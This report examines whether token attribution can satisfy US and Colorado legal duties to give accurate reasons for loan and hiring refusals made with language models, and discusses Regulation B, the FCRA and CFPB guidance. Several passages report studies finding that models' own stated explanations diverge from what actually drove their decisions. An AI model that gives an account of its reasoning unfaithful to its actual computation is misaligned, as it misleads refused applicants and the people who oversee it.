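# Whether token attribution can satisfy legal duties to explain automated decisions made with language models

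## What is token attribution, and when does a language model's decision need explaining?

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each method gives every piece of the model's input text a number, which is large if the piece had a large effect on the output and close to zero if it had almost none. Researchers mostly use these methods to study and debug models. The methods may also have a legal use, because some lenders and employers now put loan applications and CVs through language models, and the law often requires reasons for a refusal. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, which are the main factors that actually produced the decision, not plausible ones that played no part in it. A factor here is a fact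 about the applicant that a notice could name, such as length of employment.

### From an application to a probability

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Months" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "garnishment" may take several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which update each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. The model then produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into each token's probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to one.

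To get a decision out of this machinery, a lender writes an instruction, pastes in the application and asks for one word, "approve" or "deny". Suppose the model gives "deny" a probability of 0.60 and "approve" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 scattered over other words. The decision score is the log-probability of "deny" minus the log-probability of "approve":

decision score = ln(0.60) − ln(0.20) ≈ 1.10

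The score is positive when refusal is more likely than approval and negative when it is less likely. For a CV, the two words would be "reject" and "advance". Because the score uses logarithms, the conversion into probabilities cancels out, and the score equals the difference between the two words' raw scores, regardless of the probabilities of other words.

A model that gives "deny" a probability of 0.60 has not estimated a 60% chance of default, or of any other event in the borrower's life. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a chapter of an online textbook, stresses that a lender would have to calibrate such token probabilities against actual loan defaults before treating them as estimates of risk.

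Many set-ups do not yield a clean decision score. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had three open models write the probability of repayment as a number in their answer, which is different from the probability a model assigns to a decision word. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six answer formats for screening CVs, including pass/fail verdicts, numerical scores, ratings of each qualification and rankings of several candidates. Only some of these have the model choose between two words. When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of "deny" also depends on that reasoning, not just on the application.

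### Scoring the tokens

Gradient attribution measures how the decision score changes when the numbers that represent each token inside the model change slightly. It requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Perturbation attribution measures how much the decision score changes when someone removes or replaces part of the text and runs the model again. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it can require many runs. AlMarri and colleagues' method needed about 440 model calls for each loan.

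Limited access to models constrains the use of token attribution in finance. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 63% of the firms they surveyed built internal workflows on outside companies' models. A firm that uses a closed model through its provider's interface cannot compute the model's gradients.

Perturbation methods, and some gradient methods, measure against a baseline, a reference input such as a blank text or an average applicant. The plainest gradient methods need none, since they look only at tiny changes around the actual application. In the simplest perturbation method, the reference is the same application with one token missing. Take an invented application with the decision score of 1.10 from above:

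*Employed 4 months. Income $900 a week. Two late payments. Loan for car repair.*

Delete the "4", run the model again, and suppose the probabilities become 0.48 for "deny" and 0.30 for "approve". The decision score falls to 0.47, so the token "4" gets the difference, +0.63. Software can repeat this for every token and colour the text, red for a push towards "deny" and blue for a push towards "approve". Some of the tokens might come out like this:

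| Token | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | −0.06 | pale blue |
| 4 | +0.63 | deep red |
| months | +0.21 | light red |
| 900 | −0.34 | blue |
| late | +0.47 | red |
| payments | +0.15 | light red |
| repair | −0.03 | almost white |

A more obvious way to get reasons from a language model is to ask it. The answer will be fluent, but it is also generated text and is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the refusal. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) warns of this problem in mortgage lending. AlMarri and colleagues found that models' own explanations often disagreed with perturbation scores on loans from the lending platform LendingClub. Roy and colleagues found that models' stated justifications often diverged from their decisions on CVs.

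Attribution differs in kind from a model's own explanation because it comes from measurements of the model's behaviour or internals, but it can still be wrong. Where AlMarri and colleagues' scores conflict with the models' explanations, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. The property that matters is faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model relied on, not how convincing it sounds.

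### Deciding, scoring and drafting

Whether anyone has to explain the language model itself depends on its job.

A language model's decision most clearly needs explaining when the model makes the decision itself. Few organisations would say theirs does, since a person usually signs off. Cheng and colleagues describe a typical mortgage workflow in which an AI system proposes approval or denial, a loan officer reviews the proposal and makes the final decision, and the applicant receives the outcome with an explanation. If the officer reopens the file and refuses on her own grounds, those grounds are the reasons for the refusal. But if she mostly accepts what the system proposes, the refusal rests on whatever led the model to propose it, and an explanation that leaves the model out will be inaccurate. Her formal authority is weak evidence that she decided independently. In a CV-screening experiment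 cited by Roy and colleagues, biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions.

A language model can also produce just one input to a decision. In the credit-risk textbook's example, a lender collects free-text statements about why people want to borrow. A language model converts each statement into a list of several hundred numbers, and a conventional scoring model combines these with income and other structured data to reach the decision. In hiring, a language model might rate a candidate on each required qualification, with a fixed rule determining the selection. Explaining only the last step would give a loan applicant a reason like "low score on written statement", without telling her what in the statement counted against her.

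The language model's contribution therefore also needs explaining when it was among the main causes of the refusal. The explanation has to trace the decision back to the model's output, and that output back to the applicant's words. Because there is no "deny" token, attribution has to be applied to whatever number the model passed on. Summaries pose a different problem, because an omission can cause a refusal even when every later step works as intended. For example, a model might summarize a file and leave out the applicant's second job.

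When the language model only drafts the refusal letter, the lender has to explain the separate system that made the decision. That system has already ranked the reasons for the refusal, and the language model turns the reason codes into readable sentences. The textbook calls the model "a rendering engine, not a decision engine". Attributing the letter's wording to input tokens would therefore not explain the refusal. The lender also has to check that the letter gives the same reasons as the deciding system, because the language model can make an accurate list inaccurate by embellishing it.

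### Protected attributes and proxies

Reasons also help people detect discrimination. The law forbids or limits decisions based on protected attributes, such as race, sex or age. Deleting a protected attribute from the file still leaves information about it in other inputs, called proxies. Names and postcodes are the standard examples.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) isolates the effect of one proxy by giving models pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name. The models showed racial bias, and its direction reversed between model generations. Roy and colleagues, who varied names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian caste, found little or no bias in the four models they tested. These results suggest that finding no bias in one model is weak evidence that the next is unbiased.

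American lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as marking a CV down because the candidate is a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. For example, requiring ten years of unbroken employment for a job where it makes no difference could exclude far more mothers than fathers.

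### Present use in lending and hiring

Lenders mostly use language models to assist staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that most AI applications in finance, which includes credit decisions, used machine learning to make predictions or automate processes. Fewer used generative AI, the category that includes language models, and its purpose was generally to make staff more productive. Institutions told the agency they were more cautious where explainability mattered or they were unsure how the rules applied.

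Focardi (2025), in *Generative AI in Retail Lending*, surveyed 106 US lenders in August 2025. Of these, 39% had adopted machine learning for loan decisions and 20% had generative AI running somewhere in consumer loan production. It would be a mistake to read the 20% as lenders whose language models approve and deny. Respondents saw the greatest competitive advantage in assistants for employees, compliance reporting and internal analytics. (Zest AI, which sells lending software, distributes the report, so its enthusiasm needs some discounting.)

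Commercial credit looks similar. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports a late-2024 survey of 44 institutions. None had fully deployed generative AI to synthesise information for credit decisions, though 27% were piloting it. Those pilots deserve the most attention because a synthesis that a credit officer relies on is part of the basis for the decision.

European banks report a similar division of tasks. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists credit scoring among the uses of AI in general. For general-purpose models, the EU's term for the class that includes large language models, it lists drafting, summarising, coding, customer service and fraud alerts. Worldwide, Garvey and colleagues found that 71% of surveyed firms were adopting generative AI and 54% were using or piloting some kind of AI in credit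 risk, but these figures do not show how many firms use generative AI for credit risk. Much of the fieldwork on lending dates from 2024 and 2025, and use may well have grown since.

In hiring, language models play a more direct part in decisions. According to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), recruiters use them to evaluate, match and rank candidates, both within large recruitment systems and ad hoc. Ad hoc use can make a decision hard to explain later, because a recruiter who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot may keep no record of the exact input, and nobody can compute an attribution without it.

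How often the software rejects people is much less clear. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI of any kind in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as extracting data from CVs and scheduling interviews. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey by the company Resume Genius in which 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human has reviewed them. That figure comes from a MyPerfectResume poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, according to O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (2026).

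The 6% and 65% figures are very unlikely to describe the same practice, possibly because some managers count simple filters, such as a required licence, as AI. Neither figure is specific to language models, so neither can reliably show how many applicants a language model has rejected.

### The question

EBA's *Special topic*, which draws on 2024 data, doubted that explanation techniques built for traditional AI would be valid for general-purpose models. A conventional credit model takes in named variables, which may include "length of employment". A language model takes in tokens such as "Employed", "4" and "months", which scored −0.06, +0.63 and +0.21 in the invented application above. The law requires the factors that produced a decision, while attribution gives scores for pieces of text. Can a lender or an employer infer the true factors from those scores reliably enough to state them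 as the reasons for a refusal?

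## What must a lender tell an applicant it refuses?

Two federal statutes require American lenders to explain a refusal, and neither has an exception for AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit reports and the scores computed from them, requires a narrower disclosure.

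Regulation B implements ECOA, and its section 1002.9 covers notices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, also issues Official Interpretations, which are numbered comments on the regulation's paragraphs. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* supplies most of the wording that an explanation must satisfy.

Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can send the reasons with the decision or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

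The duty can also arise earlier than a lender expects. If a consumer only asks whether she would qualify, and the lender looks at her information and tells her it would not approve her, then under the comments it has refused an application and owes her a notice. A chatbot on a lender's website could easily refuse an application this way in the middle of a conversation.

A lender also cannot give missing information as its reason for refusal if it had enough data to decide. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that when an application really is incomplete and the applicant supplies what was missing in time, the lender has to evaluate it again. A refusal then starts another 30-day deadline.

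### The tests a reason must pass

The regulation and its comments amount to five tests:

1. The reason must be specific. Section 1002.9(b)(2) rejects statements that the refusal followed the lender's "internal standards or policies", or that the applicant missed a qualifying score. "Our AI system rated your application as high risk" would fail too.
2. It must be a principal reason. Comment 9(b)(2)-1 requires the main reasons for the refusal, so a true but minor one will not do.
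3. It must be accurate. Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
4. The list must be complete. For credit scoring systems, comment 9(b)(2)-4 forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.
5. The wording must fit the factor. The CFPB provides sample forms in Appendix C to the regulation, some with reasons to tick, but comment 4 to that appendix does not let a lender tick the closest reason when the actual one is missing from the form.

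The invented borrower from the previous section had been in her job for four months and had made two late payments. If her short employment was a main cause of the refusal, "length of employment" is an adequate reason. Under Comment 9(b)(2)-3, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

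This helps token attribution, which measures the size and direction of an effect but does not explain why the model responds as it does. The lender itself still needs to know the direction. The token "900", from the borrower's weekly income, had one of the larger scores in the example, at −0.34, but it pushed towards approval. A notice that gave "income" as a reason for refusal because of that score would be false.

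The accuracy test also applies to reasons that look odd. Comment 9(b)(2)-4 gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if its system scored it, even if the applicant cannot see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan. A language model's output could depend on stranger things, such as spelling mistakes in a statement about why someone wants to borrow. If those mistakes were a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to name them and could not substitute a more conventional reason from the same file.

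A lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons. Comment 9(b)(2)-1 advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but this is advice, while the duty to disclose the principal reasons is a rule. If a lender's model relied equally on a dozen factors, listing any four would leave out others that mattered just as much. The comments do not define how large an effect makes a reason principal, but they describe two ways of selecting reasons from a credit score and allow other methods that produce substantially similar results.

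### What a credit score adds

The FCRA duty depends on where the lender got its information. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists three triggers: information in a consumer report, information about creditworthiness from certain other third parties, and information from a corporate affiliate. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a record of an applicant's rent payments can give her different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report.

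A lender that used a credit score in its decision must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit rises to five if one of the factors is the number of recent inquiries about the consumer's credit.

Key factors resemble principal reasons, but they explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's credit score of 610, employment history and bank statement. The score may be low because of high credit card balances, while the model rejects the application mainly because the applicant has just changed jobs. "High card balances" is then a key factor under the FCRA, and "length of employment" is a principal reason under ECOA. Under comment 9(b)(2)-9, disclosing key factors does not satisfy the duty to disclose principal reasons.

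Under the same comment, it is also not enough for the lender to tell the applicant that it obtained and used a credit report. If the lender refuses because the report shows overdue debts, the notice has to name overdue debts as the reason.

Attribution on the lender's own model can help with only one of these disclosures. It might show that the tokens making up "610" strongly affected the decision score, but it cannot show why the applicant's credit score was 610, because another company's formula produced that number before the language model read it.

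### Is a language model a scoring system or a judgmental one?

Regulation B divides methods of evaluating applicants into credit scoring systems and judgmental systems, and the comments word the duty differently for each. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), issued when the Bureau took over the regulation, defines a credit scoring system in section 1002.2(p) as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction.

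A language model that reads an application and produces "approve" or "deny" fits the description of a credit scoring system fairly well, because it applies the same computation to every file and no human weighs the facts. If it counts as one, the lender's reasons for a refusal must relate only to factors the system actually scored.

But section 1002.2(p) also defines a stricter class, the "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system. Its developers must have built it to evaluate creditworthiness, using accepted statistical methods and data that compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The system must also be revalidated periodically. Section 1002.2(t) defines a judgmental system as any system outside this class.

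A general-purpose chatbot with a lender's instructions pasted in almost certainly falls outside the stricter class, because its developer trained it on a wide range of text to do many jobs, not on a sample of borrowers to predict repayment. The chatbot can therefore be a credit scoring system in the broad sense, because it works mechanically, and also a judgmental system by default. A model that a lender had trained further on its own loan outcomes, validated and kept under review would be more likely to qualify for the stricter class.

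The comments on judgmental systems were evidently written with a loan officer in mind. Comment 9(b)(2)-6 requires reasons that relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If a language model makes the decision, there may be no such person. And if "reviewed" just means "read", a lender could pick almost any unfavourable fact in the file and truthfully claim that the model had reviewed it, because the model processes every token.

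That reading can't be right, because with either kind of system the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors considered or scored. The classification therefore affects the reasons less than the wording suggests, so a lender gains little by calling its chatbot a judgmental system.

The distinction between scoring systems and judgmental systems matters more for what the model may consider. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a predictor, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against her. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last. A lender using an off-the-shelf chatbot should assume that the tighter rule for judgmental systems applies.

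Many lenders combine software with human review, and comment 9(b)(2)-7 requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. Applied to a language model that screens applications before an officer sees them, it gives these results:

| What happened | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| The model refused the application | The factors the model relied on |
| The model passed it, and the officer refused it | The factors the officer reviewed, even if the model had also considered them |
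| The model put it in a grey band, and the officer refused it | Both |

The comment does not address an officer who signs whatever the model recommends. An applicant refused this way has in substance failed the model's part of the evaluation, so the reasons have to come from that part.

Some lenders also have rules for refusing applicants automatically, for instance because of a bankruptcy. Comment 9(b)(2)-8 requires the lender to disclose the factor that triggered the refusal. This is easy with conventional software, which records the rule it applied. A language model instructed to refuse anyone with a bankruptcy is less dependable, because it may not follow the instruction or may refuse for another reason. The lender therefore can't infer the cause of a refusal from the instruction alone.

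### How courts have judged notices

The leading appellate cases predate this technology. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), the lender refused a man a car loan and told him that his "credit references are insufficient". The Fifth Circuit held that this explanation was not enough, because it left him guessing whether he had too few references, the wrong sort of references, or some other gap in his record.

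A lender using token attribution could add up the scores for every token in the credit-history part of an applicant's file, find a large total and give "credit history" as the reason for refusal. That reason would be true in a sense, but it would tell the applicant about as little as Fischl's letter told him.

In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a car dealer collected a customer's details, checked her credit report and decided not to send her application to any lender. The Seventh Circuit treated the dealer as a creditor and its decision as adverse action, so the dealer owed her a notice. By the same logic, a business that uses a language model to sort credit applications may owe reasons to the people whose applications it never sends to a lender.

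Both courts interpreted the duty in light of its purposes, which in *Fischl* were "consumer protection and education". An applicant who learns the real reason can improve her finances or correct a mistake in her file. The judges in *Treadway* added that lenders find it harder to discriminate when they know they must explain a refusal. A plausible but false reason defeats both purposes, because the applicant may spend a year fixing something that played no part in her refusal.

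State authorities can also act on inaccurate notices. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models in underwriting. The attorney general had alleged, among other things, that the company's notices gave inaccurate reasons.

### The CFPB's changing guidance

In 2020, the CFPB took a fairly permissive view of AI. Its article *Innovation spotlight* pointed to "built-in flexibility" in the rules, noting that lenders need not explain how a factor affected the decision or limit themselves to the reasons on the sample forms. The Bureau thought this could help lenders whose models rely on unintuitive relationships, provided "the variables and key reasons are known".

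A lender using a language model often cannot meet that condition, because the model reads text instead of named variables. According to the article, the example methods for selecting reasons dated from 1982, and the Bureau was uncertain how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning, the technique behind language models. It wanted to explore that question and invited companies to test new approaches under policies that offered some legal protection.

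Two years later the Bureau took a much firmer position. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The Bureau also added a banner to its 2020 article to note that the earlier description was incomplete.

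The circular's first footnote is the part most relevant to token attribution. It concerns post-hoc explanations, which come from analysing a model after it has been built and include attribution. The CFPB described these methods as approximations of the model and added that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

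The word "approximation" fits some attribution scores better than others. If a lender deletes the "4" from the invented application and the decision score falls by 0.63, then 0.63 is the exact effect of the deletion. The lender is guessing when it treats that number as the contribution of "length of employment" to the refusal and ranks it against other factors. The lender would have to validate this step. The circular required validation but did not prescribe a test or an acceptable error rate.

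Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample forms. The Bureau wrote that if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inaccurate reason, even if the two are closely related. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. Attribution could conceivably supply such detail, since it works on the words in the file rather than a form's categories.

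CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group (NCLC, 2025). The Bureau said it wanted to review whether each document was consistent with the law and whether it added to the burden of compliance. It did not criticise the reasoning of either circular, but said it would not prioritise enforcing withdrawn guidance during the review.

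The statute, Regulation B and the Official Interpretations did not change. All five tests come from the regulation and its comments, so they still bind lenders. NCLC argues that courts can still use the circulars' reasoning where they find it persuasive. NCLC advocates for borrowers and has an interest in that conclusion, but Hudson Cook, a law firm that advises lenders, agrees about the basic duty. Its *Sharpen Your Edge Highlights from the Data Edge* describes ECOA's notice requirements as "fully intact" for AI.

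Lenders have gained some room to argue about validation. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not explicitly require a lender to prove beforehand that its method of finding them is accurate. A lender could now argue that a reasonable, widely used attribution method is good enough, citing comment 9(b)(2)-5, which prescribes no single method for selecting reasons.

I would not rely on that argument.

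A lender may choose its own method, but it is still responsible for a wrong result. If it has never checked the method, it has little with which to defend its reasons when an applicant disputes them. The circular's demand for validation mostly followed, in practice, from the accuracy test, which still applies.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have their own guidance on models, meant to keep banks sound. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the version that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text with letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

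The new guidance doesn't cover language models. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning models for credit, so a bank that replaces one with a language model goes from having detailed federal guidance to having hardly any.

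The exclusion does not change what the bank owes an applicant. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and another footnote preserves supervisory action for violations of law, which include violations of ECOA. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" only as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound, not as a way to explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

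The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and lets banks classify their uses by the possible consequences and the degree of human oversight. But it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it is unlikely to settle how accurate an attribution method must be.

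Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, mainly about financial stability. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers struggle to ensure their models are "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending. The speech creates no legal duties, but it suggests that at least one senior official regards explainability as an unsolved technical problem.

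PYMNTS reported that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for protected characteristics in underwriting. "Length of employment" could therefore be an accurate reason for a refusal and still point to possible discrimination. The CFPB narrowed the legal consequences in 2026 by removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that using neutral criteria as proxies can still be disparate treatment.

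Under federal law, ECOA requires a lender to give its reasons for a refusal, but not to say that AI was involved. In August, NCLC (2026) urged a congressional committee to consider changing this, so that consumers would learn when a lender had used an AI model against them and would have a right to dispute the outcome.

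## What must an employer explain, and what do state and European laws add?

US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to reasons, whereas Regulation B requires banks to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Employers' duties to explain come from a federal statute on background reports, laws in a few states and, in Europe, mainly data protection law. Most of these laws require less than a statement of principal reasons.

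Federal discrimination statutes, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, forbid employers to reject applicants for certain reasons but do not require them to disclose the actual reason. An applicant usually learns it only by suing. Under the procedure the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the employer must give a legitimate reason for the rejection once the applicant presents enough initial evidence of discrimination. The Court added in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that this reason must be "clear and reasonably specific". The applicant can then try to prove that it is a pretext.

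Accuracy therefore matters in hiring too, but often years after the rejection and only for the few people who go to court. By then, an employer that let a language model screen CVs and kept no record of the inputs may struggle to name a reason. Even the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about discrimination rather than a failure to explain. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a June ruling against the company.

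### Background reports and match scores

The main federal exception is the FCRA, which applies when an employer buys a consumer report on an applicant. Such a report might cover criminal records, past jobs or debts. The employer then has three duties:

1. Before ordering the report, it must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission.
2. Before rejecting her even partly because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights.
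3. After rejecting her, it must name the company that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. It must also tell her that this company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.

The FCRA does not require the employer to give those reasons either. An applicant whose report lists an old conviction and an unpaid debt receives the whole report but has to guess which entry led to her rejection. She does get a chance to correct a mistake before the employer acts on it.

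Two job seekers filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in California in January 2026. The case tests whether these duties extend to AI match scores. Eightfold sells software that rates candidates for employers. The plaintiffs allege that it builds profiles of applicants using data they never supplied, scores each applicant from zero to five, and passes the result to employers without the notices the FCRA requires. Eightfold has responded that it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

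Whether the FCRA covers a vendor's predictions about job applicants depends largely on two definitions. The FCRA defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding her eligibility for employment, credit or insurance. A prediction of how well she would do in a job plausibly fits. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide such reports to others. A vendor can argue that it neither assembles nor evaluates this information, and only supplies software that the employer uses to evaluate its own applicants.

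That argument is stronger for software that only compares a submitted CV with a job description than for software that adds outside data. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a circular that favoured a broad reading of the FCRA for algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its guidance on credit notices.

If the plaintiffs' reading prevails, a candidate might learn before her rejection that she scored two out of five and which work history the software had on file, but not why she scored two. The FCRA's duty to disclose key factors covers credit scores, which it defines as predictions of credit behaviour, so the duty does not extend to match scores. A reporting agency may also leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it shows a consumer who asks for it. The case is therefore more about whether applicants can see and dispute what a vendor holds on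 them than whether anyone needs token attribution. It also has little bearing on an employer that runs its own language model on the CVs it receives, since no outside company furnishes a report.

### Colorado's new act

Colorado comes closer to a duty to give reasons in hiring. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, was enacted in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the act. The act covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The decision must concern employment, lending, housing, insurance or another listed field.

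The act's duties apply only if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A language model's ratings of CVs for a recruiter would often meet this test. The act does not exempt small employers or nonprofits, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the Colorado and California rules written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

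According to KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources*, the definition of the technology excludes tools that only summarise information for human review. If a model's faulty summary of a candidate's CV led to her rejection, the employer would therefore not have to explain the model's part in it.

When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it. An employer could describe that role accurately without explaining why it rejected this particular applicant, for example by writing, "An automated system scored your application, and a recruiter considered the score."

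The state attorney general had to write rules to fill in the details, and the first draft went much further than the act's own wording. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed on 11 August, would have required the following:

- **Principal reasons.** The employer must describe them accurately and "with specificity". "Internal standards or policies" is too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" is acceptable.
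- **Inferences.** If a principal reason rested on an inference, the employer must identify both the inference and the data behind it. The draft's example is a job application that failed because of what the system inferred about the applicant's socioeconomic status from her employment history and location.
- **Scores.** If a principal reason rested on a score or profile, the employer must disclose it with the underlying data. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage because of her rental history and credit score.
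- **Automatic denials and missing information.** The employer must name any fact that triggered an automatic rejection. If it rejected someone because her file was incomplete, it must say what was missing.

The draft also stated that a company "does not comply" if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence on the decision. The CFPB took much the same position on credit in its withdrawn 2022 circular. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that an employer cannot use a tool if the vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

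The provision on inferences would be hard to satisfy with token attribution. Suppose a model marks a candidate down because her street and former employer suggest that she is poor. Attribution might give high scores to the tokens naming the street and the employer, which are the underlying data. But the inference that she is poor appears nowhere in the CV, so there is no token for it to score, and someone would have to identify the inference by other means.

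The draft required less specific reasons than credit law does, though. One of its model notices gives "financial information contained in your bank statements" as a principal reason for limiting a scholarship. In *Fischl*, the Fifth Circuit rejected a phrase about as broad, "credit references are insufficient". An employer could meet the draft's standard by adding up attribution scores over whole sections of a file, without finding out which fact in each section mattered.

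Because employers would depend on their suppliers for explanations, under the draft developers were to include in their documentation, "as appropriate", instructions for determining the primary factors behind a specific output. A company that builds a hiring product on someone else's language model would have to obtain the original developer's documentation as far as possible and pass it on. Developers could protect trade secrets but would still have to provide enough information to meet the act's requirements. Such documentation might explain how to run a perturbation test through the product's interface, but it would not give an employer the gradients of a closed model.

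### What Colorado adopted

The August text is not the law. An interim draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article in a newsletter for recruiters. It describes the adopted disclosure as one that explains the role the tool played, which is the minimum in the act. This leaves open whether employers must also give principal reasons. The August provisions on reasons, inferences and scores are good evidence of what the attorney general's staff thought the act could support, but an employer should not treat them as binding without finding them in the adopted text. Employers have little need for attribution if they only have to describe the tool's role, but if they must state accurate principal reasons, the need is the same as in credit.

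According to Staney, the adopted rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. In the rules' example, the presumption applies because a hiring manager looked at each candidate's AI score, even though she also read work samples and interviewed every candidate.

The employer can rebut it with evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A record of a decision that went against the tool's output also helps. The employer has no rebuttal if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

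Colorado makes the employer prove that its reviewer judged independently rather than just accepting the system's proposal. Attribution cannot prove this, because it measures how the application affected the model's output, not how the output affected the reviewer.

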